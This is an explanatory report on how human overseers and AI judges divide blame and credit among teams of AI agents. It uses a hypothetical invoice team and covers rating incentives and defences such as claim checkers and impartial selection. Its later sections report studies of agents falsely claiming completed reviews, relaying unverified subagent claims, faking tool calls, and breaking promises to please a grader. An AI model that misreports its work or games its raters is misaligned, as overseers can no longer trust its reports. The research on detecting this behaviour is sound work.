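½[v(coder) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(both) − v(reviewer)] = ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

The reviewer's share is the same, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the total increase in the chance of failure from both mistakes. Changing one agent at a time would instead credit each with 0.70, for a total of 1.40. Shah ran the method on an artificial model with these chances and got 0.44 and 0.45, which shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but Shah didn't test its accuracy on real teams of agents.

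Replaying every step of a long trace would take a lot of compute. A sensible compromise is to have two or three different AI judges read the trace separately, then replay only the steps they name. Disagreement between them is useful because it suggests more than one repair to try. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Luna about the ReplayRCA failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of them, so asking one judge twice can also turn up another step to replay.

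The model that best judges finished runs may not be the best at monitoring runs in progress. In a second test, Canale and Soulis showed five models each run as it unfolded and let them replace one action before it took effect, without telling them whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 points, compared with 45 when it read the runs afterwards. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them.

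For the currency fault, the company should probably improve the planner's instructions and the reviewer's tests as well as the coder's routine, since all three changes would have saved the job. An engineer doesn't need to decide who was most to blame before making these changes.

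## How people divide blame and credit among AI agents

After a failure, the company's human overseer will form an opinion about who was to blame, even if the repair doesn't depend on it. That opinion may determine which agent the company replaces and how closely it watches the others. Like AI judges, people make mistakes when they assign blame. Most evidence on these mistakes comes from vignettes (short written stories that participants read and judge), and only a little comes from people working with several AI agents.

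### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated his doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of stories, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

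Each student rated both versions of a story, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each participant saw only one ending of the bypass story. Those who saw the successful ending gave ratings 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations higher, a large effect.

Telling an overseer to ignore the result probably won't help much. Of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count but still rated successes higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, and all four showed the bias. In the replication, people who said that outcomes shouldn't count also showed the bias, at 0.64 standard deviations.

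Even an outcome that never happened can affect a rating. In another of the 1988 experiments, 40 students rated a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the gamble, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if a rerun shows the invoice team's overseer that a different plan would have worked, the overseer may rate the planner's choice lower, even if it was the best one given what the planner knew.

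Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision when the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose careless planning leads to failure in 40 per cent of jobs and careful planning in 10 per cent, and the two are equally common. After one failure, the probability of careless planning rises from 50 to 80 per cent. An overseer who has read only the planner's report can reasonably use the result as evidence, but one who has read the full trace can see what the planner knew and should give the result much less weight.

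### Contributions that come too late to matter

People also consider whether a contribution could still have changed the result. In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) showed 41 people the scores of 32 invented sports teams. On each team, three athletes performed in turn, each scoring from 0 to 10, and the team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics. Participants then rated each athlete's credit for a success or blame for a failure from 0 to 10, and the three ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

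In some teams all three athletes had the same score, so only their order could explain a difference in ratings. The third athlete got 2.79 points less credit than the average of the first two if those two had already secured qualification, but only 0.71 points less if the result was still open. When the team failed, the third athlete got 1.97 points less blame if the team had already lost before their turn, and about as much blame as the others if it could still qualify.

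A partial explanation is that people give credit for raising the chance of success, which an athlete cannot do once the team has qualified. Even then, participants gave the third athlete more credit for a high score than for a low one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also ask whether the performance would have mattered if the teammates had done worse. The Shapley value allows for the same possibility by counting what an agent adds to smaller teams.

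In a second experiment, 78 people saw the same scores but learned that the athletes didn't know how their teammates had done. When all three scores were equal, the third athlete now got about as much credit and blame as the others. Athletes who know their team has already won may not try hard, but these athletes had no such reason to relax.

If the coder's first version is correct, the program already works before the invoice reviewer reads it, but the reviewer doesn't have that information. People who reason as participants did in the second experiment should therefore credit the reviewer for a careful check that finds nothing. However, the experiment's instructions stated what the athletes knew, whereas an overseer has to infer from the trace what information the reviewer had.

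The planner writes its final report after the program is finished, so people should give that report little credit for the program's success. Visibility bias would lead them to give it more. None of the experiments described here tested which effect is stronger.

Blame also depends on how teammates' jobs fit together. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, found that people blame a team member more when a complement (a teammate whose work the team also needs) succeeded than when a substitute (one who could do the job instead) did. For example, if the planner's instructions were good, the coder's faulty program stands out as the reason for the failure. But if one of two reviewers catches a fault, it does no harm that the other missed it.

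### Two advisers in a naval game

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied what people change after a bad result when they work with two AI agents. Thirty people played a naval battle game, and the analysis covers 26 of them. Each player had five aircraft to defend their own aircraft carrier or attack the enemy's. One agent recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and the other how many to send to attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to make each one. They could watch the running score but saw the final score only at the end.

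Both advisers gave flawed advice. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored best when they sent them late and gradually. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, but according to the researchers, attack timing affected the score less. A player who had done badly by following both advisers therefore had more to gain from overruling the defence adviser than the attack adviser.

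After a bad game, players who kept the same overall defence strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their attack timing. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players saw a loss as a sign of too little defence, so they held aircraft back from the attack without changing how they defended. The researchers conclude that players struggled to tell which adviser's recommendations needed correcting.

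The researchers infer this from what players did in the next game, but a player may have known that the defence was at fault without knowing how to improve it. The game after a hard one was also always easier, which could have changed how people played. After each game, players rated their trust in each adviser and said whether it had given a completely wrong suggestion, but the paper doesn't analyse these answers. Every player had two advisers and the same delayed score, so the experiment can't show that either feature caused the mistakes.

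The coefficients and standard errors in the main test of attack timing imply that it covered only 27 games, which raises a further doubt.

| Timing of attack | Bad games | Good games |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

These counts seem to include every game in each group, even those after which the player didn't change the timing. If so, the test compares how often early and late attacks went badly (11 of 15 games versus 2 of 12), not how often players switched. That difference would make delaying the attack a reasonable response to a loss. The study is weak evidence that overseers correct the wrong agent, but it is a good reason to test whether they do.

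### Sharing responsibility with an AI

An overseer who works alongside the agents also has to judge their own part in a failure. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants. Participants weren't told which member had caused the mistake. They divided responsibility between an employee and a teammate, who was either an AI or another person. In some versions the participant was the employee, and in others an outside observer.

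In all four studies, the employee's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, by between 7 and about 14 points out of 100. For example, 296 people who imagined themselves in the team took 59 per cent of the responsibility beside an AI and 48 per cent beside a colleague. People don't always blame themselves more than the AI, though. In the first study, participants took less than half of the responsibility beside an AI (48 per cent), compared with 41 per cent beside a colleague.

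Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to decide. In their second study, perceived freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference. But participants rated each member's freedom after dividing the responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that fit how they had divided it. The researchers also hadn't registered their predictions in advance.

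Carro and Lagnado (2026) got a different result in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, when the story made clear who had decided what. In the story, one party gave an instruction and the other hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
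| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 87 | 57 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one party ordered the other to commit the crime, participants blamed the person more than the AI, whichever role the person had. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whichever party decided to hack. They also blamed a person more than an AI in the same role. For example, a person who decided to hack received 94 points of blame, while an AI that did so received 74.

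The studies differ on whether the person or the AI gets more blame when the two work together, but their designs explain much of the difference. In the bank loan studies, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and participants divided responsibility on a single scale, so giving more to one party meant giving less to the other. In the third hacking story, participants knew that the AI had chosen the crime, and they could blame both parties as much as they liked. Both sets of results fit the idea that people blame whoever seemed free to act otherwise.

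In another study, closer to a team of agents, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool got 79 points of blame, the language model 70, and the user 28. The user had received 50 in the earlier study with a single AI. Adding the AI's developer to the story also reduced the user's blame but barely changed the AI's.

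Participants rated each party separately, so the scoring did not force this result. The comparison is between different groups of participants, so it needs repeating. If it holds, an overseer may get less blame when a report names the planner, coder and reviewer than when it refers only to "the AI".

How responsible overseers feel also depends on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone and choose how to handle ten critical situations. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible than those with more, but having two, four or six made no detectable difference.

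The participants with one action could also reject it, but rarely did. An approval button may therefore leave the invoice company's overseer feeling less responsible, even with a "reject" button next to it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to add choices that give the overseer no real control.

### Blame for the nearest human

Other people may blame an overseer even when the overseer had little choice. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system, drawing on several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

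*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies the idea to military teams of people and AI. An operator may see what is going wrong but feel unable to change it, have to decide too quickly to understand it, or be slow to intervene in a system that needed little supervision before. Someone who approves dozens of the coder's requests an hour could easily be in the same position.

An experiment offers some support for Elish. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases in which an AI had contributed to harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where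 the AI had received blame, depending on how the researchers counted, the jurors moved some of it to the user or the victim.

Some of this movement may involve no new bias. Suppose a juror first gives 40 points to the company and 20 each to the user, the victim and the AI. Dividing the AI's points among the others in proportion to their shares raises the user from 20 to 25, although the juror's view of the user hasn't changed. The experiment also shows that the human who absorbs the blame can be the victim, who may never have operated the system.

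Other experiments have found that people blame AI and human agents about equally for the same task. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two such experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, though participants gave humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future. Studies of self-driving cars also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver had both erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

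Most of these experiments don't directly test Elish's claim, which is about people who get more blame than their control justifies. Participants who read the loan stories weren't told how much control the employee had, so they may reasonably have assumed that the employee could overrule the AI. A better test would describe the same failure with an overseer who could only approve the coder's work, one who could edit it and one who could stop the job. Equal blame for all three would be strong evidence for a moral crumple zone.

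### What the invoice team's overseer may get wrong

One agent's misconduct may also damage the reputation of the others. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who learned of an AI's immoral act judged other AIs more harshly. A human assistant's misconduct affected views of human assistants but not of people in general. If a coding agent hides a failed test, an overseer may therefore distrust a reviewing agent that did nothing wrong.

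The table applies these findings to the invoice team. All the mistakes it lists are predictions, including those supported by some evidence, because none of the experiments used a team like this one.

| Possible mistake by the overseer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Calling the planner reckless for skipping a test only because the program failed | Vignettes about doctors and gamblers |
| Blaming the coder more than the planner because the coder carried out the plan | Vignettes about a language model and a tool |
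| Distrusting the reviewer because the coder misbehaved | Vignettes about AI and human assistants |
| Taking more responsibility for an unexplained failure than they would beside a human colleague | Vignettes about bank employees |
| Changing the wrong agent's instructions after a failure | One game with 26 players |
| Giving the planner most of the credit for a working program | No direct test |
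| Ignoring a careful review that found nothing | No direct test, and sports vignettes suggest that people can avoid it |

The prediction about the coder is uncertain because people also tend to hold leaders responsible for very bad results. An overseer who sees the planner as the team's leader might blame it more than the coder. In the hacking story, the language model directed the tool but had no title that suggested leadership.

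The largest gap in the evidence concerns credit, because in most of the experiments with AI, people judged only harmful outcomes. There seems to be no published experiment in which people divide both credit and blame among three or more language-model agents. Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked about both, but for teams of three human athletes.

People may divide credit differently from blame. Parakh and Feigh cite a 2025 study by Joe Brailsford and colleagues, which found that people using everyday AI systems tended to share responsibility for good results but to hold a single party, either the AI or the person, responsible for bad ones. In the game that Okada and colleagues studied, the person who chose the safer position claimed 47 per cent of the credit when a human pair won a reward, but accepted only 30 per cent of the blame when a predator caught them.

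If overseers of agent teams share credit but concentrate blame, their ratings could be unfair over many jobs. Suppose the three invoice agents contribute equally to eight successes and two failures. The overseer gives each agent a third of a point for every success, but takes a full point from the coder for each failure. The coder ends up with 0.67 points and the other two with 2.67 each. If the overseer had also shared the blame equally, all three would have 2 points.

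## Guarding against agents that play to the rater

When a company uses ratings to train its agents or to decide which ones to keep, the ratings also shape how its agents behave later. If a failure lowers an agent's rating far more than a success raises it, agents that avoid difficult work will score higher than those that take it on. This can happen even if no agent intends to fool the rater.

### How a bias becomes an incentive

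Suppose the company tries ten versions of the planner's instructions on many jobs and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The real quality of the versions varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. Some versions also produce reports that the judge overrates, and this bias varies independently with a standard deviation of 8. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 10, and the best of the ten will typically score about 15 points above average. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the share of that lead that reflects better work is

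6² / (6² + 8²) = 36 per cent,

or about 5.5 points. The remaining 10 points are bias. The company has mostly selected for reports that appeal to the judge, although the planner may not know that a judge exists.

Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns a high reward, applies the same pressure repeatedly. It can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then had to choose between keeping a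 promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The experiment tested single models, not teams, and these versions of o3 are not public. A planner might learn what the invoice company's judge rates highly and favour that over what the company wants, though this is only a prediction. But if the judge overrates confident reports, this kind of training would reward a model for writing them.

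### What people do for a better rating

In psychology, *impression management* means trying to influence how others see you. One form is ingratiation, such as flattering the boss or agreeing with them. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* pooled earlier studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a larger one on how much people liked the ingratiator.

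In another meta-analysis, Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation correlated with ratings at .33 in laboratory studies and .21 in workplaces. Many of the outcomes they pooled combined performance ratings with interview ratings and signs of career success, so these figures don't isolate the effect on performance ratings. Barrick and colleagues (2009) found that impression management correlated at .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with ratings of job performance.

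One plausible reason for the difference is that an interviewer has little else to go on, while a supervisor sees months of work. An overseer who reads only the planner's report is more like the interviewer.

People can also improve their position by giving their rivals low ratings. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students address letters and stuff envelopes for 30 minutes, in groups of eight. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and scored their quality from 0 to 1. A postal worker with no stake in the result did the same. All the students earned about a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some groups the top producer also won $25.

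| Pay | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus based on a supervisor's rating | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus based partly on peers' ratings | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their ratings could affect who won the bonus, the students reported their rivals' output as about a fifth lower than the postal worker's figure. They mostly undercounted rivals who had made more envelopes than they had, typically reporting a lead of four envelopes as three. They marked down quality more widely, perhaps because a low quality score is easier to defend than a wrong count.

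The students also made the fewest envelopes under this arrangement. Only 60 per cent of them expected the others to count their output correctly, and this expectation statistically explained the fall in quality-adjusted output. However, the students reported this expectation after the work was over, so their answers may partly reflect how the session had gone. The published 2010 version reaches the same main conclusion, that competition increases effort only when there are no office politics.

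AI agents may not become discouraged as the students did. But if the company keeps only the highest-ranked agent, a reviewer gains from marking down the coder, just as a student gained from marking down a rival. The size of the prize probably matters too. In the *Sabotage in Tournaments* experiments, a larger pay gap between winners and losers increased both effort and sabotage. Participants sabotaged less when the behaviour was explicitly called "sabotage".

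### Reports of work that nobody did

There is direct evidence that agents report more work than they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking whether a payments program was ready for release. The files fitted within each model's context, and the instructions did not tell or pressure the agents to lie. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

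Agents left at least one file unread in 68 per cent of runs. In 53 per cent of these incomplete runs they falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27 per cent they didn't mention the omission. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
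| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The last three columns are percentages of the incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

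These rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Some newer models may also be more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Anthropic's earlier models to falsely claim it has finished a task.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs in which the team read every file. But when runs were still incomplete, the final report hid the gap 83 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this happened more often than without subagents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since delegation may have completed the easier runs and left the harder ones incomplete. The main agent may also have believed a subagent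 that wrongly said it had read its share.

Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the invoice coder reports that all tests passed, the planner may repeat this to the company without looking at the results. A rater who sees the claim in both messages might think two agents had confirmed it.

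False claims are also common in ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. It also examined a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated the success of the work. Because the collection includes only claims that users caught, this figure doesn't show how often agents exaggerate.

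Many of these reports mixed real work with a false conclusion. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the developer's request remained unfinished. A rater who saw the passing tests could easily have believed the report.

There is some reason to suspect that ratings caused these false claims, though nobody has shown it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still hid the gap in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

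### Whether teammates notice a harmful member

Teammates might catch an agent that misleads the rater. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested whether agents notice a harmful teammate in a fast cooking game. Teams of four agents had three minutes to make as many soups as they could. In some teams, one agent had hidden instructions to break its promises, take over other agents' jobs or leave ingredients in inconvenient places.

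Teammates named the harmful agent in 88 to 97 per cent of games, depending on the type of harm. This standard was easy to meet, because a message could count even if it only asked that agent to bring an ingredient. Teammates named the agent and described the problem in the same message in 61 per cent of games with a promise-breaker, but only 31 per cent with an agent that misplaced ingredients. Teams clearly recovered from the promise-breaker but hardly at all from the agent that misplaced ingredients, whose harm appeared several steps later.

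The researchers also told some teams to identify who was causing a breakdown and confront them. With the agent that misplaced ingredients, this raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. But it cut the output of teams with no harmful member from 8.0 to 5.0, because the agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault. At those rates, the instruction is worth giving only if more than 59 per cent of teams contain such an agent:

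2.1p > 3.0(1 − p),

where p is the share of teams that do. The cost would probably be lower for the invoice team, whose agents don't have to stop cooking to reply. All the agents in the game also ran on one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and none of them was competing for a rating.

### The behaviour each bias would reward

An agent can gain from a biased rater without lying. If the rater relies on the planner's final report, the planner gets to describe everyone's work. If the rater judges decisions by their outcomes, an agent can protect its score by leaving risky subtasks to others. For example, handling currencies might fail in 40 per cent of jobs and formatting the output in 5 per cent. An agent that always chose formatting would look better than an equally capable agent that handled currencies.

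| Bias in the rater or the ratings | Behaviour it would reward | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility bias | Long reports and frequent messages | Predicted, though current AI judges tend to mark down padding |
| Visibility bias | Taking the final word | Predicted |
| Visibility bias | Reporting unfinished work as complete | Observed in agents, but its link to ratings is unproven |
| Outcome bias | Avoiding risky subtasks | Predicted |
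| Self-serving bias | Blaming earlier steps or other agents | Predicted as a tactic, though agents do excuse themselves more than others |
| Halo effect | Flattering the rater | Observed in people, predicted in agent teams |
| Role bias | Seeking the orchestrator's role | Predicted |
| Severity towards rivals | Giving competitors low scores | Observed in people, predicted in agents |

Blaming earlier steps could work especially well on a judge that looks for the first mistake in a failed run. The reviewer could truthfully say that it inherited every fault it missed from the coder, but leave out that its own job was to catch them.

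### Checking claims against the record

The most direct defence is to compare each claim in a report with the trace. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker running on GPT-6 Astra that picks out the claims in a report, looks for evidence in the trace and explains its verdicts. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to find such claims.

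At these rates, in 100 similar reports FaithDetector would catch about 103 bad claims, miss 15 and wrongly flag 10 good ones. The test left out claims that the record couldn't settle, and such claims may be common. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected from developers' complaints, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

Checking every report means paying a model to read every trace. Checking only some of them is cheaper but requires a larger penalty for false claims. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for a complete review and 60 for honestly reporting an incomplete one. If the company checks a fifth of the reports and the checker catches 87 per cent of the false claims in them, an agent that falsely claims a complete review goes undetected 83 per cent of the time. Even if it earns nothing when caught, it averages about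 83 points, more than the 60 it would earn by being honest. The company would have to deduct at least 130 points for each false claim it catches to make honesty score higher.

This defence also depends on a record that the agents can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The invoice company should therefore have the software that runs the tests save the results where no agent can edit them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that reasoning text alone can change an AI judge's verdict, so the judge should also treat an agent's reasoning as a claim to check.

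Even a perfect check of claims would miss a true report that leaves out which agent found a fault.

### Separating an agent's score from the scores it gives

If agents rate one another, the company can stop them from gaining by marking rivals down, but ignoring self-ratings isn't enough to do this. Suppose each agent's score is the average of its two teammates' ratings, and the company keeps only the agent with the highest score. The planner has a score of 74. The reviewer gives the coder 80, and an honest rating from the planner would be 76, so the coder would win with 78. If the planner gives the coder 60 instead, the coder's score falls to 70 and the planner wins.

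*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) defines a selection rule as *impartial* if the scores an agent gives to others do not affect its own chance of selection. Researchers developed such rules partly for peer review, where authors compete with the people whose work they judge. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) points out that authors close to the cut-off can gain by rating others below their honest estimate, even if everyone declares conflicts of interest.

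One way to make a rule impartial is to divide the agents into groups and have them rate only members of other groups. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) uses this method. Suppose the company has ten coders and wants to keep four. It splits them at random into two groups of five, has each group rate the other and keeps the two highest-rated coders from each, so no coder can improve its own chances by rating another unfairly.

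The drawback is that the best four may not be split evenly between the groups. They fall two in each group only 48 per cent of the time, so even with perfectly accurate ratings, the company keeps an average of 3.4 of them.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Researchers measure it by comparing the agents a rule selects with the highest-scoring agents it could have selected. A rule is α-optimal if, in every case,

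expected score of the selected agents ≥ α × highest possible score.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) proved that when every agent has to vote, no impartial rule can be more than 3/4-optimal. This is a worst-case limit, so the typical loss may be much smaller.

*PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) avoids fixed groups by letting the number of winners vary, and its method was more accurate than earlier ones in the paper's tests. Even more simply, the invoice company could keep every agent whose average rating from its teammates is above 50. The planner would then gain nothing by marking down the coder, but the company couldn't decide in advance how many agents to keep.

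Under impartial rules, an agent's ratings don't affect its own score. This removes one reason to lie, but it also means the agent gains nothing by reading the trace closely before rating others. Two agents can still agree to give each other high scores, because each benefits from the other's ratings. These are further reasons for the invoice company to use its agents' comments on one another as feedback and leave the scores they give each other out of the decision.

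### Paying for found errors

Since a rater may overlook a reviewer's careful work, the company could reward the reviewer directly for every fault it finds. The danger is that the reviewer will then report anything that might be a fault. If a confirmed fault earns r points and a false alarm costs f points, reporting a suspicion pays when its chance of being right is above

f / (r + f).

With a reward of 4 for a correct report and a penalty of 1 for a false one, the reviewer gains on average by reporting anything with more than a 20 per cent chance of being a fault. That may be sensible for a program that controls payments, but someone has to check every report, and up to four in five of the weakest ones will be wrong. With equal rewards and penalties, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the reviewer will leave some useful suspicions unreported.

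The kitchen experiment suggests that encouraging accusations can do harm, although it changed only the agents' instructions and did not reward them. Rewarding a reviewer for finding errors also leaves careful checks that find no fault unrewarded. If the coder shares the reward, it even gains by leaving easy faults for the reviewer to find.

The company could reward the coder for admitting its own mistakes before anyone else finds them. That reward would have to be smaller than the reward for getting the work right, or the coder would do best by making mistakes and confessing to them.

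## Testing the ratings and correcting them

Rewards and penalties only help if the ratings behind them are roughly right, so the company should test its rating process before acting on a score. Suppose it trusts the rater who gave the planner 50 of the invoice team's 90 points, the coder 35 and the reviewer 5. The reviewer costs $1 per job and seems to add very little, so the company removes it. The success rate then falls from 90 to 60 per cent. If a faulty program costs $200 to fix, the company saves $1 per job but loses $60 on average, and it may not notice for weeks.

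### Swapping what shouldn't matter

A swap test keeps the work fixed and changes something that shouldn't affect its score. To test for role bias, the company has the judge score the same message twice in separate conversations, once under the planner's title and once under the reviewer's. It can also swap the order in which the agents' work appears, or pad each agent's messages in turn.

The number of pairs it needs depends on δ, the smallest shift worth finding, and σ, the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores:

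n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. If σ is 1.5, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.3)² = 196 pairs, and detecting a shift half that size takes 784. For short messages, the 392 scores in 196 pairs would cost less than $3 at the highest price Lukassen and colleagues paid for a 2026 judge.

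A test that finds no significant shift doesn't rule one out. With 196 pairs the margin of error is about 0.21 points either way, so if the measured shift is 0.05, the true shift could be 0.26. The pairs should come from different jobs, because messages from one job may share the same quirks. Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests title, order and length separately for each of three agents, it has a 37 per cent chance of at least one, assuming the nine tests are independent.

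The average shift can also understate the effect of a label that raises some messages' scores and lowers others', as filenames did in Popov's experiment. To check for this, the company can have the judge score some messages twice with nothing changed, then compare the differences between the two scores with the differences after a label swap. If the standard deviation of the differences is 1.0 with nothing changed and 1.5 after a swap, the label adds about 1.1 points of variation per message (√(1.5² − 1.0²)), even if its average effect is zero.

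Human overseers may remember their first score, so each person should see only one version of a message, which means the test needs many more scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes about 700 scores of each version.

Swap tests can also separate a change in the work from a change in the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had agents answer questions, then answer again after reading scripted replies from six other people. When all six replies gave the same wrong answer, the agents' answers moved towards it. Six judges then scored each revised answer with and without seeing the replies. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent difference came from the judge.

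On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave higher scores when the replies it could see were all correct and lower scores when they were all wrong. Four of the other five judges did the opposite, and the remaining judge's scores barely changed. Averaging the scores across judges would have hidden much of this difference. Most of these judges were small, older models, but the invoice company can run the same test by having its judge score the finished program with and without the agents' discussion.

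### Planting errors and rescues

A swap test can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not which of its scores is right. To find that out, the company needs cases with known answers. It can insert a currency fault into the coder's program in a recorded run and check whether the judge blames the coder. It can also edit a run into two versions, one in which the reviewer finds a serious fault and one in which the planner finds it. In each version, the judge should credit the agent that found the fault.

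Measures of consistency can't replace such cases. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed science answers against lists of ten claims. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, changing only the design of the test answers moved this measure from 0.01 to 0.68.

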